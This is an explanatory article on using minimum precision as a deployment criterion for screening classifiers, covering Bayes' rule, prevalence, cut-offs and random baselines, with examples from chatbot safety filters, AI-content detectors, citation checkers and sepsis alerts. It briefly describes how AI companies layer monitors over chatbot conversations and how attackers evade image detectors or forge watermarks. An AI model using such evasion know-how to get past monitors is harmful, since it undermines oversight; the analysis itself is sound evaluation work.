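# Minimum precision as a deployment criterion for screening classifiers

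## What a screening classifier does and what precision measures

A screening classifier checks many cases and flags some for further action. Examples include spam filters, sepsis alarms in hospitals, detectors of AI-written essays, and the filters that AI companies run over conversations with their chatbots. All of them make mistakes, and precision measures one kind, flagging a case wrongly. It is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, meaning they are what the classifier is meant to find. If a spam filter flags 100 messages and 90 of them are spam, its precision is 90%. In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value (PPV). Some developers and institutions deploy a classifier only if its precision reaches a stated minimum.

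### From score to consequence

Most screening classifiers compute a score for each case, often a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the case looks more like a positive. Someone chooses a cut-off, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it. What happens to a flagged case depends on the institution running the system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a screening system with several stages. A fast classifier scans conversations for content related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about the company's safety policy, checks what the classifier flags and blocks replies that it classes as high-risk. Accounts that reach a defined level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a human one, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. In some higher-risk uses, another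 classifier monitors the chatbot's internal activity and pauses a reply while a separate check runs. The reply resumes if the check finds nothing harmful.

At the start of that chain, a wrong flag wastes some computing or causes a pause that the user may barely notice, but at the end a customer loses an account. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive security work. When the concern is violence, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, escalate it or find grounds for a ban. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent.

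The harm a wrong flag does depends largely on whether someone reviews it before acting. If it leads only to a second look, it wastes a reviewer's time, which adds up over thousands of flags, but it need not harm anyone else. If someone acts on it directly, a teacher may wrongly accuse a student of handing in an AI-written essay, a surgeon may operate unnecessarily, or a platform may close a legitimate account. The same classifier can be used either way. For example, an essay detector's flag may prompt a quiet conversation or open a misconduct case. When reviewers check flags first, the precision that matters most is that of the flags they uphold. A classifier with low precision can therefore be part of a careful process, provided that reviewers examine the cases themselves and don't just approve every flag.

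### Four kinds of outcome

Suppose that a company screens 10,000 chatbot messages, of which 100 ask for dangerous help and 9,900 are harmless. The classifier flags 278 of them. Comparing its flags with the truth gives four cells:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 198 false positives | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,722 |
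| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of all cases that are truly positive | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Precision (PPV) | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 80 / 278 | 28.8% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
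| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags | 198 / 9,900 | 2% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases that the classifier sorts correctly | (80 + 9,702) / 10,000 | 97.8% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.288 × 0.80 / (0.288 + 0.80) | 0.42 |

The numbers are invented, but the error rates are plausible. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on repairing safety classifiers, starts one of its tests from a classifier with 81% recall and a 1.9% over-blocking rate.

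Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both get worse as false positives increase. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, points out that they treat false positives differently. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless messages that are wrongly flagged. Here it is 2%, which sounds low. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually dangerous, and the same 198 mistakes make up 71% of the flags. The two percentages differ so much because harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. At a higher prevalence, the same error rates would give much better precision.

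A classifier with precision below 50% is wrong more often than right when it flags something. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses that threshold to judge a classifier that sorts AI security incidents into categories. The classifier's precision ranged from 93% for the best category to 13% for the worst. A classifier that rarely flags anything but is right when it does can have high precision and low recall.

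F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Stanford's natural language processing group gives the example of a search engine that returns every document it has. Its recall is 100%, so the ordinary average of its precision and recall can't fall below 50%, however useless the results. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.02%. People disagree about whether a single score should decide deployment.

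### Why accuracy misleads

The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 97.8%. A program that never flags anything would miss every dangerous message but have an accuracy of 99.0%, because it would classify all 9,900 harmless messages correctly.

People have been making this mistake since at least 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued daily forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Over three months he made 2,803 forecasts, and 96.6% of them were correct. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Tornadoes also struck on 23 occasions when he had forecast "no tornado". In today's terms, his precision was 28% and his recall was 55%.

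Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate. Gilbert said the fallacy was to treat the two forecasts as equally difficult. Nearly all of Finley's successes were correct forecasts of no tornado, so his overall accuracy showed little about how well he predicted tornadoes. One of Gilbert's replacement measures left out those 2,680 successes. It divided the 28 correct tornado forecasts by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, which gives 23%. Precision, recall and F1 also leave out true negatives, so correctly classifying obvious negatives does not raise a classifier's score.

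Finley's forecasts did have some value, which accuracy also doesn't reflect. When Finley forecast a tornado for a district, the chance of one was 28%, compared with less than 2% on an average occasion.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

Practitioners use "threshold" both for the cut-off on the score and for the minimum precision a tool must reach. The cut-off is a setting inside the classifier, while the minimum precision is a standard for accepting or rejecting the classifier, and someone who knows nothing about scores can set it.

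A classifier's cut-off and its minimum precision are easy to confuse when their values are similar. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) applies a classifier to excerpts from company calls to find mentions of workforce disruption. Its cut-off is 0.9208 and its minimum precision is 0.90, but the similarity is a coincidence. Among the cut-offs with a precision of at least 0.90, it uses the one with the highest recall, which has a precision of 0.901 and a recall of 0.585. *DACTYL* sets a cut-off for its essay detectors in much the same way, and also tries fixing a maximum false-positive rate instead. A cut-off of 0.90 does not guarantee 90% precision, because a score need not be a probability.

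Raising the cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) shows this for a model that flags students at risk of failing a computing course. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) shows it for a model that looks for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface, in satellite radar images.

| Task | Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
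|---|---|---|---|
| Students at risk | 0.40 | about 0.50 | about 0.92 |
| | 0.50 | about 0.59 | 0.87 |
| | 0.65 | about 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Internal waves | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The higher cut-off reduced the wave detector's false positives from 26,472 to 6,193 without retraining. This saved a lot of expert attention with a modest loss of recall. However, no cut-off reached the project's F1 target of 0.95. Moving the cut-off only selects among the combinations of precision and recall that a given model makes possible, so if none of them is good enough, someone has to build a better model.

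Raising the cut-off does not always raise precision, though. It removes the flags with scores between the old value and the new one, so recall can only fall or stay level. Precision rises if the removed flags have a smaller share of true positives than the current flags as a whole, and falls if they have a larger share. Low-scoring flags are usually the worse ones, so precision usually rises. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes the curve of precision against recall as a saw-tooth, because each additional correct result pushes precision up and each incorrect one pulls it down. Near the top of the scale, so few flags remain that a single error can halve precision. Above the highest score there are no flags, and precision becomes 0/0, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes.

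A larger reversal appears in *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026), a study of rules for finding mathematics problems in AI training data that duplicate problems from standard tests. Each rule flags a pair of problems if their wording overlaps heavily or if a measure of their similarity in meaning reaches a cut-off. On one part of the data, raising that cut-off from 0.95 to 0.98 lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.70 and recall from 0.63 to 0.30. Precision fell because most of the false positives came from the wording test, which the cut-off does not affect. The weighted count of false positives fell only from 60.5 to 55.5, while true positives fell by more than half.

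### What a deployment criterion is

A deployment criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding whether a tool may be used. It specifies a measure and the minimum value the tool must reach, and it should also specify what happens if the tool falls short.

Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin set five cut-offs and a minimum precision of 90%, with every uncertain case counted as an error. If no cut-off passed, the study would report the failure and keep the minimum unchanged. Two reviewers then labelled 594 pairs without seeing the scores. On the 448 pairs set aside for choosing a cut-off, precision ranged from 5% to 21%, so Xin chose none. On the remaining 146 pairs, the best cut-off reached 78%. A study that hadn't fixed its minimum in advance could have set it at 75% after seeing this result and reported a pass.

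A deployment criterion can use measures other than precision. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a repaired safety classifier has to come within five percentage points of its earlier recall and over-blocking rate. If over-blocking means the false-positive rate, a classifier screening the 10,000 messages above would still pass if its recall fell from 81% to 76% and its false positives rose from about 190 to about 685. Its precision would drop from 30% to 10%.

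A minimum precision for a screening classifier concerns the cases that the classifier flags. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) uses the similar term "deployment precision" for a property of the acceptance test: the probability that a candidate model that clears a release test is acceptable. A candidate clears by passing a required number of separate tests. Raising that number lets through fewer bad candidates but also fewer good ones, much as raising a classifier's cut-off reduces both false and correct flags.

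Precision is an attractive criterion because it measures how often flags are right, which is what the people who deal with them want to know. In the example, 29% of flags are right. A user whose account is frozen cares more about that figure than about the 98% of harmless messages that pass without trouble. A reviewer facing 278 flagged messages cares about it too, because it determines how much of the day will go on false alarms. Recall matters more to people who never see a flag, such as anyone who might be hurt because of the 20 dangerous messages that got through.

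## How prevalence turns the same error rates into high or low precision

Two institutions can run the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, and get very different precision, because precision also depends on prevalence. The relationship is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and counting is enough to derive it here.

### Bayes' rule as a fraction and as odds

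Suppose a classifier screens N cases. Of these, N × prevalence are positive, and it flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are negative, and it flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of flags, and N cancels:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

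The rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Among flagged cases, the odds that a case is positive are the true positives divided by the false positives:

odds after a flag = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × recall / false-positive rate

The odds that a flagged case is a target equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio does not depend on prevalence, so a flag multiplies the odds by the same number however rare the target is. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2/3, or 66.7%.

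Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its likelihood ratio is 18. This is what happens when it screens 100,000 cases at four different prevalences:

| Prevalence | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
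| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 5.5 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 55.5 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Once positives are rare, almost every case is negative, so the number of false positives stays near 5,000 while the number of true positives falls in proportion to prevalence. Precision is 50% when the ratio of negatives to positives equals the likelihood ratio, which for this classifier happens at a prevalence of 5.3%. A later section calculates the corresponding prevalence for other minimums. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 98% of the flags are wrong, even though a flagged case is almost 18 times as likely to be positive as an average one.

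At low prevalence, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching the remaining positives. If this classifier had perfect recall, its precision at 1% prevalence would rise only from 15.4% to 16.8%. If it kept its 90% recall and cut its false-positive rate to 1%, its precision would be about 48%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses these last figures to describe a detector of AI-made images, which would make more false allegations than correct ones despite its low error rates.

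### One detector on three pools of candidates

The arithmetic is old, but people can seldom observe its effect in real data, because that requires knowing which flags were wrong. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had that information for a detector of economic announcements. The detector flags a stretch of time if the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index moves sharply within two minutes. US statistical agencies and the Federal Reserve publish the times of their announcements, so the researchers could check every flag against an independent record.

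The detector ran on three pools of candidate dates. The first, the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, contains only dates with real announcements. The second contains the first Friday of each month, when the jobs figures usually come out. The third contains the sixth to the sixteenth business days of each month, and most of these dates have no inflation release because the figures come out only once a month.

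| Pool | Candidates | Prevalence | Flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.183 |

The detector's precision on the inflation days was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' rule gives. Someone who had validated it on the Federal Reserve meetings and the first Fridays, and who thought of precision as a property of the detector, would have averaged those two results and expected 0.955. Combining the flags from all the pools gives a precision of 0.41, which is wrong for every pool.

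Huang and colleagues based the forecast of 0.177 partly on the recall they had measured on the inflation days themselves, about two-thirds, so it was not blind. They also used a false-positive rate of 36.1%, which they derived mathematically. Deriving that rate and checking it against a simulation had exposed a bug. The detector compared a two-minute price move with the normal variation over one second, without adjusting for the difference in time, so it flagged more than a third of ordinary windows. A forecaster who knew that rate but had only the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve meetings would have predicted about 0.23, still far closer to the truth than 0.955.

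A detector this bad could look almost perfect because precision hardly responds to the false-positive rate when most cases are positive. The Federal Reserve's calendar had no negatives to flag, so the detector's precision there would have been 100% at any false-positive rate. On the first Fridays, given two-thirds recall, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would have had a precision of 99.7%, and one with a rate of 36% would have had 89%. On the inflation days, the same two detectors would have had 89% and 18%. High precision on a mostly positive test is therefore almost no evidence that the false-positive rate is low.

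The detector's false-positive rate on the first Fridays was a warning sign. It flagged 11 of the 36 that had no announcement, or 31%. A developer who has to test on a pool with unusually high prevalence should therefore report the false-positive rate separately, along with the number of negatives, since a rate from 36 cases is very uncertain.

Huang and colleagues would require precision to be measured on the pool where the detector will run, or calculated from that pool's prevalence, rather than carried over from another pool. They also simulated fixing the detector's scaling bug. At 2% prevalence, the faulty detector had a precision of 5.3%, while a detector with the correct scaling and a false-positive rate of 0.27% had a precision of 88.2%. High precision is hard to reach at low prevalence, but it is still possible if the false-positive rate is low enough.

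### Choosing a tool and deciding whether to use it

Prevalence matters more for deciding whether any tool is good enough than for choosing between tools. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested detectors of fabricated citations, the invented or garbled references that language models sometimes produce. Some scientific conferences now screen submissions for them. Fakes make up 54% of the 1,119 bibliography entries in the main part of the benchmark, but the researchers consider 2% realistic for real submissions. The table shows four of the language models they tested, all of which now have successors. The likelihood ratios and the precisions at 54% are calculated from the error rates.

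| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both precision columns, and would at any other prevalence. The odds that a flagged entry is fake are the prior odds times the model's likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the same for every model, so they cancel when we divide one model's odds by another's. When Gemini flags an entry, its odds of being right are about 1.6 times those of Opus, whether fakes make up 2% of the entries or 54%.

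Whether a classifier meets a fixed minimum precision depends on prevalence. If a conference required a precision of 50%, all four models would pass on the benchmark but fail on the conference's submissions. Kim and colleagues calculate that the precision of Opus 4.7 would rise from 2.9% to 71.6% as the share of fakes increased from 0.5% to 30%. A benchmark can be enough to find the most precise of several tools, but deciding whether to deploy one also requires an estimate of prevalence.

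That estimate is often uncertain, and 2% may be too high here. GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, or about 1%. Kim and colleagues point out that the share of individual citations that are fabricated must be well below that. The share may be higher in submissions than in accepted papers, but if it is nearer 0.5%, more than 19 of every 20 flags will be wrong, even with a good tool.

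A classifier with a lower false-positive rate can still have lower precision. A simple program that checks whether each reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, resolves has a false-positive rate of 4.3%, lower than that of any of the language models. But it catches only 22% of the fake references, so its precision at 2% prevalence is 9.4%, lower than that of both Gemini and Opus.

The most precise tool is not always the best choice. Gemini, for example, misses more than half of the fabrications. Kim and colleagues recommend a tool with high recall where missing a fabrication would be much worse than making an extra check, or where human reviewers can handle the false alarms. Their own best system sends a language model only the entries that a rule-based program can't settle. With 99% recall and a 3.7% false-positive rate, it would have a precision of about 35% at 2% prevalence. They developed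 the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

### Balayla's "prevalence threshold"

A graph of precision against prevalence for a useful classifier is steep on the left, where positives are rare, and nearly flat on the right. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, gave the name "prevalence threshold" to the point where the curve bends most sharply. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, has a simpler formula for it:

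prevalence threshold = √(false-positive rate) / (√recall + √(false-positive rate))

When precision is plotted against prevalence, the slope of the curve is exactly 1 at the prevalence threshold. For the classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that threshold is 19.1%. Precision there is 80.9%, and the threshold and the precision at it always add up to 100%. When prevalence falls slightly, precision falls by fewer percentage points than prevalence does if prevalence is above the threshold, and by more if it is below. At 1% prevalence, the slope is about 13.

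Balayla's threshold is a reasonable warning about where precision becomes sensitive to prevalence, but it can't show how much precision is enough. Its formula contains only the two error rates, with no term for the harm of a wrong flag or the benefit of a correct one. The formula therefore doesn't support Balayla's description of the threshold as the level below which classifiers "start to fail".

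The prevalence threshold gives perverse results when used as a pass mark. A classifier with 99% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate has a threshold of 1.0%, so it would fail at 0.5% prevalence, even though 98% of its flags there are correct. A much weaker classifier, with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, has a threshold of 33.3%. It would pass at 35% prevalence, where 32% of its flags are wrong. The location of the bend in the curve also depends on how the graph is drawn. If precision and prevalence are both plotted as log odds, the relationship is a straight line.

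Balayla applied the idea to a COVID-19 swab test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, for which the threshold is 9.3%. Because less than 9.3% of the population was infected at any one time, he concluded that a significant proportion of positive results were false. The threshold alone can't support this conclusion, because with those error rates about 91% of positive results would be correct at 9.3% prevalence, 83% at 5% and 49% at 1%. Whether false positives were a serious problem depended on how far below 9.3% the prevalence was, and working that out requires an estimate of the prevalence and Bayes' rule.

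### When the error rates change too

All these calculations use a common simplification: they hold recall and the false-positive rate fixed while prevalence varies. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, though it notes they may vary with prevalence.

*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model called Jev 1.13 on detecting workflow smells, which are questionable settings in the files that automate the building and testing of software, such as a job with no time limit. On a benchmark of 1,710 cases, half of them positive, the model had 72.5% recall, a 9.5% false-positive rate and 88.5% precision. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 46% if only 10% of cases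 were positive.

The researchers also had 874 cases from 46 other workflows, with a prevalence of 31.5%. Applying Bayes' rule to the benchmark's error rates predicted a precision of 77.9% for these cases, but the observed precision was 71.7%. The change in prevalence explained nearly two-thirds of the drop from the benchmark's 88.5%. The rest came from a higher false-positive rate, which had risen to 14.9%. Recall had also risen, to 81.8%, which alone would have raised precision to about 80%. The prediction error would have been larger at 10% prevalence, where the benchmark's error rates give a precision of 46% and the new ones give 38%.

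How the benchmark was built may explain part of this. It includes only cases where human annotators confirmed the output of a rule-based program, which probably removed many of the cases a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

A test's error rates can vary with the mix of people tested, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most tests measure something continuous, such as blood sugar, and that people close to the cutoff are the easiest to misclassify. Error rates therefore depend on how many people in the group are close to the cutoff. In one study they cite, the likelihood ratio of an exercise test for heart disease was 17.0 among patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 among those with higher blood pressure.

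They illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with visitors to its orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another report, on the general population, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The doctor correctly expects 10% of patients to have a bacterial infection. At that prevalence, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the hospital report's error rates, and a 50% chance using the population report's.

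It is hard to predict whether a forecast based on error rates from one prevalence will overestimate or underestimate precision at another. In the simulation that Usher-Smith and colleagues use to represent a move from hospital patients to the general public, specificity improves as prevalence falls, because more of the healthy people are far from the dividing line. Applying Bayes' rule with the hospital's error rates would then underestimate precision. In the workflow study, the false-positive rate rose at the lower prevalence, and the forecast overestimated precision.

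Hard negatives are negatives that closely resemble positives. For example, a blood marker that helps to diagnose heart failure may also be raised in patients with kidney failure. For a filter that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, hard negatives include questions from people who defend computer systems. Suppose such a filter has 90% recall and wrongly flags half of the hard negatives and 1% of other harmless messages. If hard negatives make up 1% of harmless messages, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.5%. If a security company signs up and that share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 5.9%. At 1% prevalence, precision then falls from 38% to 13%, although neither the filter nor the share of dangerous messages has changed. Testers who fill a test set with random everyday messages will miss this drop.

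Detectors of AI-made images have to deal with generators that did not exist during training. Jia and colleagues compare published results for many detectors. FatFormer was right 98.2% of the time on one standard test set and 76.7% on another. SAFE was 88.4% accurate on images from unfamiliar generators, but 58.6% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of subject. Re-digitizing an image, for instance by scanning a print of it, can make detection even less reliable. Several established methods recognized fewer than half of the fakes after this treatment, and one recognized 0.1%.

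Choosing a new cut-off on recent labelled cases might sometimes be enough to repair the damage. A detector may still generally score fakes higher than real images, even though the old cut-off no longer separates them well. Jia and colleagues see signs of this in results where accuracy has dropped much further than a measure of ranking.

Citation checkers have a similar problem with recent publications. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too new for its training data, its false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Its recall also rose, from 83.7% to 95.8%, because it flagged most of what it did not recognize, so anyone monitoring only recall would have seen an improvement.

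**Adaptation.** People who know that a classifier is screening them may change what they do. Jia and colleagues distinguish routine processing, such as a platform compressing an image to save space, from adaptive attacks, such as an attacker compressing an image after learning that this defeats the detector. They argue that a single robustness score covering both does not describe either one. Evasion reduces recall without reducing false positives, so it also reduces precision. If evasion halved the recall of the classifier in the first table to 45%, its precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 15.4% to 8.3%. Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose, for example by copying the hidden watermark of an AI image generator onto an image from another source.

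### Monitoring after launch

Precision measured before launch may not hold, because both prevalence and the error rates can change. The number of flags is a poor warning signal. In the first table, when prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, precision falls from 15.4% to 1.8%, but the number of flags falls by only 13%, from 5,850 to 5,085, which a busy review team might not notice.

Checking a random sample of flagged cases measures precision directly, without estimates of prevalence or error rates. Reviewers need evidence the classifier didn't use, such as the official announcement times that Huang and colleagues had. Otherwise they may accept a false positive for the same reason the classifier flagged it. This check doesn't find positives the classifier missed, so estimating recall also requires a sample of unflagged cases, which must be large if positives are rare.

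Precision can fall because screening has succeeded. Balayla describes a "screening paradox" in which screening leads to treatment that prevents a disease, the disease becomes rarer, and the test's precision falls. Similarly, a platform that bans most of its spammers should expect a larger share of its spam flags to be wrong, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. The platform may then need to raise the filter's cut-off or stop acting on flags automatically.

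Rerunning the classifier on a fixed set of labelled cases helps to show whether the population or the classifier has changed, because a change in the population does not affect results on those cases. When another company hosts the model, the classifier can change without the user's knowledge. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same citations in May and September 2026, under the same model name and with the same prompt and settings. Its recall rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Its F1 on the benchmark improved from 0.83 to 0.89, but at 2% prevalence its precision would have fallen from 17.6% to 10.7%, from just above Gemini 2.5 Pro's May result to well below it. A conference that had approved the tool in May with a minimum precision of 15% would have been using a tool below that minimum by September.

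## Why beating a random guess by a margin guarantees little

A developer who has no particular minimum precision in mind may instead require a classifier to beat a random guess by some margin, such as 10 percentage points. Random guesses are right less often when positives are rare, so this rule sets a lower minimum precision for rarer targets. But the minimum doesn't depend on what happens to the people whose cases the classifier flags.

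### The precision of random flags

Suppose a program flags each case with the same probability q, without looking at it. If the prevalence is p, then N cases include N × p positives and N × (1 − p) negatives. On average the program flags a share q of each group, which gives a precision of

(q × N × p) / (q × N × p + q × N × (1 − p)) = p

Both q and N cancel, so the precision equals the prevalence whatever share of cases the program flags. Bayes' rule gives the same answer because the program's recall and false-positive rate are both q, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag leaves the odds unchanged. The precision of a small batch of random flags can be above or below p by chance, but on average it is p. Flach and Kull point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015) that a program that flags every case is at the far end of the same baseline, with perfect recall and a precision of p.

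Random flagging has a precision equal to the share of cases that are positive. If a coin toss decides which of the 10,000 messages in the first section to flag, it flags about 50 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,950 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 1%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) note in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the baseline is 9% when negatives outnumber positives by ten to one. It is 50% only when half the cases are positive. People often assume the baseline is 50%, probably because it is for other measures. A coin toss has 50% accuracy at any prevalence. The chance level is also 50% for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

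Comparing precision with the 50% of a coin toss can make a classifier look worse or better than it is. At 2% prevalence, a precision of 20% is ten times what random flagging would give, whereas at 60% prevalence, a precision of 55% is lower than flagging everything would give.

### The likelihood ratio that a margin requires

To beat a random guess by a margin m, a classifier needs a precision of at least p + m. The odds that a flagged case is positive must then be at least (p + m) / (1 − p − m). Those odds equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so dividing by the odds before the flag gives the likelihood ratio that the classifier needs:

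likelihood ratio ≥ (p + m) / (1 − p − m) × (1 − p) / p

For a margin of 10 points, this works out as follows:

| Prevalence | Precision needed | Share of flags that may be wrong | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 89% | 12.2 |
| 5% | 15% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | 2.25 |
| 45% | 55% | 45% | 1.49 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | unreachable without zero false positives |

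Above 90% no classifier can pass, because precision can't exceed 100%.

The requirement is lowest near the middle of the table. The formula expands to 1 + m / (p × (1 − p − m)), which is smallest when the product p × (1 − p − m) is largest. The two factors always add up to 1 − m, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The minimum is therefore at p = (1 − m) / 2, which is 45% for a 10-point margin.

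Many benchmarks are close to this balance. Positives made up 50% of the workflow-file benchmark described earlier and 54% of the fabricated-citation benchmark. A 10-point margin is therefore easiest to reach on the kind of test developers often use, and much harder to reach in deployment.

Saito and Rehmsmeier give an example of a classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5. On 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 60%, which just meets a 10-point margin over the baseline of 50%. On 5 positives and 15 negatives, its precision is 33%, which misses the margin because it is only 8 points above the baseline of 25%. If the classifier were approved on the balanced test and deployed at 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 1.5%, half a point better than random flagging, and more than 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

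The margin also shrinks for the citation checkers described earlier. GPT-5.1 beat the baseline by 17 points on the benchmark, but would beat it by only 2 points at 2% prevalence.

Measuring the margin at the right prevalence avoids this error, but it doesn't make the margin a good standard. With a 10-point margin, a classifier with 11% precision passes at 1% prevalence, even though 89% of its flags are wrong. At 80% prevalence, a classifier with 89% precision fails. Wrongly closing someone's account does them the same harm in both cases. If that harm justifies requiring 90% precision when spammers are common, it is hard to see why 11% should be enough when they are rare.

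A larger margin doesn't solve the problem. At 1% prevalence, a margin of 49 points ensures that at least half the flags are right. But a developer who chooses 49 points for that reason has already chosen a minimum precision of 50% and could state that instead. The same margin is impossible to meet at any prevalence above 51%, because precision would have to exceed 100%.

A statistically significant improvement over random flagging doesn't guarantee adequate precision either. If the tool with 1.5% precision flags 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, about 150 of its flags will be right. Random flagging would get about 100 right and almost never more than 130, so the tool is clearly better than chance, but about 9,850 of its flags are still wrong. With enough data, any likelihood ratio above 1 will produce a significant result, because the test only rules out luck as an explanation for the difference,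 however small it is.

### Sepsis alerts that pass with most flags wrong

Epic Systems' health-record software, for example, includes a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Its first version did poorly in a University of Michigan validation published in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite its precision as 12% in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. That is almost twice the baseline but only 5.5 points above it, so this version would have failed a 10-point margin.

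The first version's AUROC ranged across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found an average of 0.65, below Epic's own figures. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models.

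Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the systems, they set the cut-off in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. Lift is precision divided by the random-guess baseline.

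| Health system | Prevalence | Precision | Margin | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
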